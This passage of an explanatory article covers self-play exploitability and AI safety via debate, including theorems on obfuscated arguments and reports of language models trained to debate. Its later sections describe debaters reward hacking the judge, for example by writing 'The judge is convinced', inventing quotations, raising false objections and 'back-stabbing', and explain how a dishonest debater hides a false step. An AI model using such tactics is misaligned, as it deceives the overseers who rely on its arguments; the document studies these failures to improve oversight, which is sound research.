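- The *magnet term* pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, the magnet, with strength α. The magnet is often the uniform policy, which rewards randomness.
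- The *proximity term* keeps the new policy close to the current one, π<sub>t</sub>. The step size η controls how far it may move.

The maximum has a simple formula. If q(a) is the payoff of move a, its new probability is proportional to

[π<sub>t</sub>(a) × ρ(a)<sup>αη</sup> × exp(η q(a))]<sup>1/(1+αη)</sup>.

With a uniform magnet and α = η = 1, this is the square root of the number we computed for plain self-play. From the same starting point:

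| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Payoff | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | |
| Probability × exp(payoff) | 0.500 | 0.321 | 0.195 | |
| Square root | 0.707 | 0.567 | 0.441 | |
| After one update (rescaled) | 0.412 | 0.330 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| After two updates | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.282 | 0.08 |

The square root pulls the probabilities together by more than the payoffs push them apart.

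Sokota and colleagues prove that the method converges in zero-sum matrix games if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The divergence from the end point then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per update. In the example, this guarantees that the divergence at least halves with each update, and it falls to about a third. A version for game trees has the same kind of guarantee if it uses the sequence form and exact payoffs, but neither result covers a neural network.

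### Where the magnet leaves the policy

The end point is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players prefer better moves but still sometimes make worse ones. It is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. With a uniform magnet in a matrix game, each move has a probability proportional to exp(payoff/α). In rock-paper-scissors, this gives the true equilibrium. But if one of Alice's two statements wins 60% of debates and the other wins 50%, whatever Bob does, then with α = 0.2 she uses the worse one 38% of the time.

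One can weaken the magnet gradually or move it. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs magnetic mirror descent until it settles, makes the result the new magnet, and repeats. Yu and colleagues prove that every round brings the players closer to an equilibrium. The proof requires exact updates and, with the usual divergence, an equilibrium that gives every pure strategy some probability. Many games have no such equilibrium because some moves are never worth playing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the version for neural networks has no guarantee. *NashDreamer* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no convergence results exist for a moving magnet, but it seems to overlook the *NashPG* result.

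In debate, the choice of magnet would matter even more. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the regularised policy can make a statement at most e<sup>1/α</sup> times as likely as the magnet does, which is about 485 million times for α = 0.05. With a uniform magnet over 2^1000 statements, even a statement that always wins would almost never be chosen, and the debater would produce gibberish. If the magnet is a pretrained language model that produces the winning statement once in a million samples, the same factor can make that statement likely.

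### Measuring exploitability

We can compute exploitability exactly by fixing one player's policy and finding the opponent's best response, working back from the end of the game. This takes one pass through the game for each player. Rudolph and colleagues' software uses the sequence form, which is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game trees. OpenSpiel, the standard library for such research, ran out of memory on all five of their games.

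In larger games, researchers estimate exploitability by freezing the policy, training a new network to beat it, and reporting how much that network wins. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, describes this as a common approximation. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), some estimates were negative. True exploitability can't be negative, so those trained opponents must have played worse than an equilibrium strategy would.

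Among several trained opponents, the best one gives the tightest bound. Comparing two policies by these bounds can still mislead, since a policy may look safe only because its weakness is hard to find by training.

A lower bound can still prove that a policy is weak. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the policies with the highest Elo ratings (scores computed from wins and losses) from several self-play methods for the video game Street Fighter. A newly trained opponent learned to beat each one more than half the time.

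Self-play can also produce exploitable policies in games with perfect information. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-authors trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Like Go, debate has perfect information, so debate policies learned by self-play may be exploitable too.

### Why win rates can mislead

Win rates between trained policies are easier to measure than exploitability, but they depend on which policies are in the pool. Suppose five policies play rock-paper-scissors against each other. Three always play rock, one always plays paper, and one plays all three moves with equal probability. The paper player has the highest average score, +0.75 per game, and the even mixture scores 0. If the three rock players switch to scissors, the paper player drops to −0.75 and the even mixture still scores 0. The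 even mixture is the only one of these policies that no opponent can exploit, but it doesn't rank first in either pool.

Circular strengths also make progress hard to judge, because policy C may lose to policy A even if C beats B and B beats A. Testing against a fixed set of opponents doesn't solve this. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such testing can reward brittle agents that exploit quirks of those opponents while remaining exploitable themselves.

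### A comparison of seven algorithms

In 2022, Sokota and colleagues compared magnetic mirror descent with NFSP and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex. They estimated exploitability using trained opponents. Magnetic mirror descent did best, while PPO didn't reliably improve with training.

Rudolph, Sokota and colleagues suspected that PPO's poor results came from the wrong settings. PPO also maximises payoff, and uses clipping to limit the size of each update. It usually includes a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness, which acts much like a uniform magnet. Their *policy gradient hypothesis* is that properly tuned generic policy gradient methods like PPO are competitive with or better than deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

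They tested seven algorithms on the five benchmark games described earlier:

| Algorithm | Basis |
|---|---|
| NFSP | fictitious play |
| PSRO | double oracle |
| ESCHER | CFR |
| R-NaD | regularisation with a moving reference policy |
| PPO | generic policy gradient |
| PPG (phasic policy gradient) | PPO with an extra training phase |
| Magnetic mirror descent | generic policy gradient with a magnet |

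For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five on ten new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 combinations will partly have been lucky. Every run lasted 10 million steps. The 7,000 runs, 5,250 for tuning and 1,750 for evaluation, took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

The generic policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in some cases. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO succeeded only sporadically, in Dark Hex. In the four games on a 3 × 3 board, PSRO's median exploitability over the 50 settings was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 means losing every game to a best response. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

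Much of PPO's poor reputation comes from its settings. The generic methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults come from single-agent problems, where an agent has little reason to stay unpredictable.

Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established the hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar to one another. They tested one representative of each rival family, although there are dozens of variants, especially of PSRO. Good settings may lie outside the range they searched. In preliminary experiments, exploitability was still falling for every algorithm after 10 million steps, so a slower method might catch up.

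The search may also have slightly favoured the policy gradient methods. It started from the entropy coefficient in the 2022 paper by Sokota and colleagues, who had tuned their method on two of the same five games, whereas most of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc poker, a toy game with 936 information sets. ESCHER did not have this disadvantage, because its starting values came from its own authors' work on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger version of Dark Hex, but it still did worst.

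### Later tests

Other groups have since found much the same pattern. Yu and colleagues tested NashPG, which uses PPO with a moving magnet, on seven games, including two of the original five. NFSP and PSRO often converged more slowly than NashPG, and in some games their final results were worse. NashPG usually reached lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, though the two were about equal in head-to-head play in Liar's Dice and Battleship.

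Yu and colleagues also investigated why R-NaD had done badly by replacing its unusual update rule with PPO while keeping its moving reference policy. This closed most of the gap with NashPG in the larger games, so R-NaD's weakness there seems to come from the update rule rather than the moving reference.

Comparisons of this kind remain sensitive to tuning. *GARIP* (2026), which uses a running average of past policies as the reference, reached an exploitability of 0.074 on Leduc poker at default settings, against 0.55 for magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet. But when each method had its best settings, the results were consistent with a tie. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tuned the generic methods until they beat the figures of Rudolph and colleagues, then reported a new variant with over 15% lower exploitability than any of the tuned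 methods. The variant is also a policy gradient method, so the result supports the general approach while showing that the standard versions can be improved.

PSRO does better than regularised policy gradient methods in at least one kind of game. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* studies games whose moves are continuous quantities. Standard PPO represents its choice as a single bell curve, which is too simple to express the equilibrium in most of the games tested, and regularisation can't fix that. The paper's own method uses a mixture of several curves and gets close to equilibrium quickly. PSRO gets closer still if it trains for longer, because it adds another curve with every new policy.

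Plain policy gradients also work at larger scale. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a policy for a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the policy beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The deployed version averages the network's parameters over recent training. This has no game-theoretic justification, but the averaged network was consistently stronger than the latest one.

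### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank is revealed only when it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for the belief-based search that works in poker.

DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned Stratego through R-NaD self-play and did no search during play. It reached the top three on Gravon, an online games platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this ranking overstated its strength, because most strong players had left the site by then and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated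 player in the game's history.

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. They trained it by self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both over time. When the regularisation fell too fast, the policy improved quickly at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. When it fell too slowly, the policy stayed weak.

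Ataraxos also searches before each move:

1. A second network, trained on the self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many possible arrangements from it.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from those arrangements, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
3. It applies one more step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision, using these values, and draws its move from the result.

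Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. But when the researchers removed the term that keeps the new policy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1733. Without that term, search found moves that work only against the quirks of Ataraxos's own policy. A debater that searched against a copy of itself would run the same risk.

In a 20-game match in 2025, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received a bonus for each win or draw. The match was therefore partly a test of exploitability, with a human expert in place of a trained opponent. As with a trained opponent, another player or a program might find a weakness that he missed.

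Training was also cheap:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |

Both programs learned from scratch, and Stratego can be simulated at millions of moves per second. Sokota and colleagues expect their techniques to work on other problems that have fast, accurate simulators. A debate simulator would have to include the judge. If a human took five minutes to judge each debate, 160 million debates would take about 1,500 years of continuous work.

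## Whether an honest debater can afford to play well

Self-play can only find strategies that the network can carry out. Even with perfect training, honest debate could fail because the honest side needs to do more computation than it can. So we have to ask who wins when both debaters have unlimited computing power and, separately, whether a debater with limited computing power can find the winning moves when it is right.

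### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues settle the unlimited case with a theorem. They replace the human with a polynomial-time judge, a program whose running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. For any problem in *PSPACE*, there is such a judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps.

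The proof uses the standard fact that one can rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of the form "there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, there is a statement z such that…", ending in a test that the judge can run. Alice chooses the "there is" statements and Bob chooses the "for every" statements, so Alice can force a win exactly when the chain is true.

The prime-counting debate from earlier shows how much this demands of the debaters. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She says that four are below 8, which is true, and that three are between 8 and 15. Bob knows there are only two in that range, so he challenges it. She says that one of her three is between 8 and 11 and two are between 12 and 15, and he challenges the second group. She then claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. When he challenges 14–15, she has to say that 15 is prime, and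 the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

The judge checked one number, but Bob had to know the true count at every stage, as an honest Alice would. The best known exact method for counting the primes below 2^1000 takes about 2^500 steps. The theorem assumes that both debaters can do this work, however many steps it takes.

### A hundred steps, one of them false

In practice, both debaters will be limited, and one might hope that this handicaps a liar as much as an honest opponent. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that it doesn't. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It arises when the following conditions hold:

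1. Both debaters know that Alice's conclusion is false.
2. Her argument has many steps, and only a few of them are false.
3. Neither debater can work out which steps those are.
4. The argument is too long for random checks to be likely to find one.
5. Some honest arguments are equally long and would also collapse if a few steps were false. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument has a flaw he can't locate.
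6. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

In both cases, the judge then sees one side present a long argument and the other say there is probably a mistake somewhere in it, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. A judge who trusts such arguments will accept false conclusions, but rejecting them means rejecting true conclusions too.

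Suppose Alice's argument has a hundred steps, exactly one is false, and Bob can't tell which. He can honestly say only that each step is 99% likely to be true. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he exposes the false step in 1% of debates and loses the other 99%. A judge who starts out thinking Alice's argument is equally likely to be honest or to contain one false step should be only 50.3% confident in her after one step checks out, and 67% confident after fifty different steps do. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge has to check 95 steps. If Alice splits each step into a hundred smaller ones, and only one of all these is false, a single random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

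For example, suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from cryptography, is prime. Quick tests show that it isn't, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers of this kind. Alice divides the candidates for its smallest factor into a hundred ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. One of these statements is false. If Bob could always tell which, he could keep subdividing that range until he found the factor, so pointing out the flaw is as hard as factoring the number.

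Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. To defend a false claim F, she picks a claim A that seems about 50% likely and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. She defends each with another pair, worded so that only the pair supporting the false assertion contains an error. After seven rounds, she has 128 claims, of which one is false, and it could be any of them.

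Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, because the judge can understand that finding factors is hard. In their physics debates, they saw no similar sign that an argument should be distrusted, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They conclude that limited debaters can establish only what they could have verified with their own computing power. This reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a polynomial-time judge to check, possibly with some random choices.

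### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and make honest play affordable within it. Everyone agrees in advance on instructions for reaching an answer. In the simplest version:

1. Alice writes out every step of following the instructions.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
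3. The judge reads only those steps. Alice wins if the disputed step is correct, and Bob wins otherwise.

If the instructions take T steps, each honest debater needs computing time of order T log T, and the number of questions put to a human doesn't grow with T. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Its strategy is simply to follow the instructions itself and compare the results. For a hundred-step argument, the honest debater does a hundred steps of work and the judge does one.

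A liar can no longer make a large claim without spelling out the argument for it. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factor in some range, Alice would have to write out the test of every candidate factor in that range, which she can't do. She may still find an answer by intuition or any other means, as long as she can then present a complete argument that people could check.

Human judgements vary, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out those with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and says that three quarters of people would call it flawed. Bob can accept this or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge asks a sample of people whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

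This version assumes a limit, K, on how much small errors accumulate. If every probability of a human answer is off by at most x, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K times x. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human answers required grows with K² but not with T, the number of steps in the argument. For an arbitrary argument, however, K can be as large as T, and the method saves effort only if K is well below √T. Even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, although a tighter proof could probably reduce this.

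Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that a complete argument in steps people can check is short enough to write down. Both assumptions may fail when the argument depends on an expert's reasons. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often rely on concepts they trust from experience, and that the same argument can be vastly longer when spelled out for a layperson.

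### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers and later co-authors, goes back to splitting claims into parts so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. But Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities, and Alice has to show where they are wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a provisional answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
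2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines the sub-claims' answers and hence an answer to the main claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
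5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Bob can answer the obfuscated hundred-step argument without locating the flaw. He says that the conclusion is almost certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains almost nothing in step 4. If she picks a step to pursue, it is probably true, and the 99% probability Bob gave it is too low by only one percentage point.

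But Bob could say the same about an honest argument whose hundred steps are all true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion, yet off by only one percentage point on each step. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for honest arguments only if they are *ρ-stable*. This means that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

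Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 of them, chosen at random, are wrong, the conclusion is certain to fail, but each supporting study has a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 26%, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, a single error overturns it and ρ is 50. For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100.

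### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for each strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to at most

(the fraction of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

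where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. This second half of the theorem doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can cost an honest Alice the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one.

With three levels of splitting, the reward for honesty is only 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ = 100.

Bob's reply needs a circuit of size proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may call on Alice's strategy. With ten sub-claims per split, two levels, questions of 1,000 bits and ρ = 4, the theorem sets η at 1/1,280 to ensure that Alice is right more than 75% of the time. The circuit then has about 7 × 10^19 gates, leaving out the unknown constant. This is an upper bound from the proof, and a good estimator may need far fewer. The paper calls Bob's effort "comparable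 to their opponent", which is accurate only in the sense that Bob's computation is a fixed multiple of Alice's, however powerful she is.

The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probability of each sub-claim given the others, and the proof didn't work. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability, as above.

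### Who commits first, and what the regret bound proves

The guarantee of correct answers holds at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. An honest Alice loses nothing by committing first, since her guarantee holds whatever strategy Bob plays. Bob has to go second because, in the proof, his strategy is built from copies of hers.

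The minimax theorem would make the order in which the players choose their strategies irrelevant, but only if they can use mixed strategies. As stated, the result on Bob's replies covers each of Alice's individual strategies but not mixtures of them, so it doesn't establish that Bob has one strategy that works against all of Alice's.

The proof uses a no-regret algorithm, *online gradient descent*. Bob's estimates start out uniform. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the truth, the algorithm adjusts them to defeat that test. The regret bound limits the number of adjustments, so after fairly few of them, Alice can't distinguish the estimates from the truth.

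However, each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, and according to the paper the algorithm "cannot be run". As with Lipton and Young's short lists, the argument shows that a compact strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. The argument also doesn't cover training by regret minimisation. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to a best response.

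### A simpler protocol, and a lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with an objection. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to them, meaning that ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he computes using a linear program, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim.

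Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her claim. If the majority are against it, she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding one of these by checking a single study at random. If she says that only 50 support it, Bob might have to check all 50, but under the new rule he can object instead.

In general, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ per round, or 1/ρ^d over a debate of d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a liar with 95% probability. Going through every sub-claim would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million.

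Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is or how Alice plays. Honest play is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, and it no longer matters who commits first. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest Alice only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of queries can't be reduced much. If the best available way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. If a conclusion can only be supported by a hundred steps that must all hold, that is about a hundred queries. The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, so new debate rules can't fix the problem of obfuscated arguments unless they exploit some regularity in how people judge.

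Other recent work removes the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge, again with limited computing power and access to human judgements. Li and colleagues describe one such result, which requires the conclusion to survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers. This requirement is a special case of their own condition.

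### Whether real questions are stable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* predicts that ρ will be small where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law, but it doesn't measure ρ for any real question. Many important arguments are clearly unstable. A mathematical proof fails if any one line is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated their earlier protocol with legal contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost millions. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long chains in which one error could undermine the whole argument.

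The paper suggests using a proof-checking program such as Lean to verify the mathematics and debate to handle the rest. That would help with theorems, but contracts and physics explanations written in ordinary language are harder to split up this way.

Alice must also be able to answer the sub-claims in her stable argument. Irving explained in an online discussion that, without this requirement, one could use algebra to rewrite any problem to have plenty of redundant evidence. The rewritten problem would be stable, but its sub-claims might be impossible for any debater to answer.

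When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol on a research forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. The 2026 lower bound supports her caution because it shows that sensitive arguments still require a lot of computation under any rules of this type.

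Another forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, criticises the original paper's method for making arguments stable, which takes a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. If the pieces share a source, they can all be wrong together. The author says that no specialist has checked the argument, and the revised paper no longer includes the method. The new definition of stability allows for errors that occur together, as in the example where 17 studies fail at once, but it can't make shared evidence reliable. If all 66 studies used the same data set and the data were wrong, every study would be wrong, and so would the conclusion.

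### Whether training would find the honest strategy

These theorems show that an honest strategy requiring a certain amount of computation exists, but not that training will find it. The gap between the two is widest for prover-estimator debate, where nobody can run the procedure that constructs Bob. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, since it should fall below a known threshold if she is often wrong. This check works only if Bob plays well, because a dishonest Alice could score above the threshold against a poorly trained Bob. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that trained agents did exploit weak estimators.

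The protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this problem because Bob's strategy is an explicit recipe. But Alice still has to learn from a weak signal. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a liar may win as many as 63 of every 64 debates, while an honest debater wins all 64. Training has to detect that difference of 1.6 percentage points despite other sources of noise.

Irving and colleagues anticipated a further difficulty in 2018. Each debater stays honest because the other can expose its lies. But if both learn to be honest, neither gets to practise refuting lies, and both may forget how. A debater that goes back to lying will then win for a while.

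## What happens when language models are trained to debate

Several groups have trained language models to debate, or have optimised them for it with methods that need less compute. In one large experiment, a critic kept a model from learning to fool its judge. But critics have also learned to win with false objections, and nobody has shown that a pair of trained debaters is close to equilibrium.

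### Debaters with assigned answers

Early experiments mostly used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions from the gpt-3.5 noise experiment, and likewise hid the passage from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a judge model found most persuasive. Judges answered more accurately after these debates than after *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign.

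Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges became more accurate as the debaters' skill, measured by win rate against other versions of the model, increased. Anthropic (2023) had tried a similar plan without significantly improving judge accuracy. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that stronger debaters helped the judge in debate but not in consultancy.

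In these experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half of the assigned answers were wrong. Such training can help a judge choose between two answers, but it can't teach a model to give better ones. The judge also couldn't see the passage, so a debater could help simply by quoting the relevant lines. In the newer experiments, one model proposes its own answer and the judge sees the whole problem. The original proposal needs training to win to make a model's opening answer more accurate, and these experiments can test whether it does.

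### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test so far. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge model gets 66.7% of the validation problems right when it tries to solve them itself. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so a weaker model is judging a stronger one for most of the training.

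The researchers compared three sources of reward. They knew the correct answers, but with the first two sources they used those answers only to measure the results.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Program that checks her answer against the correct one | 77.3% |

Checking answers directly gives an approximate ceiling on how well a judge could do. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and this ceiling (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

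The gain of two points is small, and it rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with verified answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. Finding the peak also requires the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situations debate is meant for.

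Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, which is called *reward hacking*. She learned to write in the voice of the judge or Bob, with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". This happened in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

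The judge's reliability differed in the same way. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking, so a run without a critic at the lower rate would be a useful comparison. Slower learning probably doesn't explain everything, though, because it alone should lead to the same peak, and debate's peak was somewhat higher.

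### How the critic wins

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. This restored the balance, although at 150 words Bob used bold text and emphatic language and still occasionally dominated. They think that debate training will probably, by default, lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

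Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. His default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved as he did when told to argue against every solution. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward outweighed the instructions because Bob earned a vote only when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

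A separate experiment suggests that Bob's mathematical ability wasn't the main limitation. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

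Kenton and colleagues tested whether more debate could make up for a weaker judge by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. This weakened judge was more reliable with a critic than without one, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. The reply did not help the normal judge.

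The added statement helped, although it also led Bob to invent quotations from Alice's solution and Alice to respond by accusing him in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's initial solutions improved.

### Better answers from a less accurate judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a sharper split between the quality of the answers and of the judging. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended up between that of a proposer with no critic and that of one that learned from verified answers.

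In the longer, four-statement version of the debate, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to use strong language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. It often agreed with the proposer in its first critique, then condemned the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab".

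A proposer can keep learning from such a judge because training compares its solutions with each other. For each problem, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each debate. If the critic lowers every solution's chance of winning by the same amount, the subtraction cancels that effect.

Suppose 90% of the proposed solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge is right 85% of the time. If a harsher critic brings the acceptance rates down to 35% and 5%, the judge is right only 41% of the time. But a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so the proposer has as much reason as before to get the answer right. That incentive disappears if the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often.

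The example also suggests that the two training experiments disagree less than their summaries imply, because they use different measures. Wells and colleagues report the share of verdicts that are right, which falls by more than half in the example. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews coefficient, which would fall only from 0.27 to 0.19.

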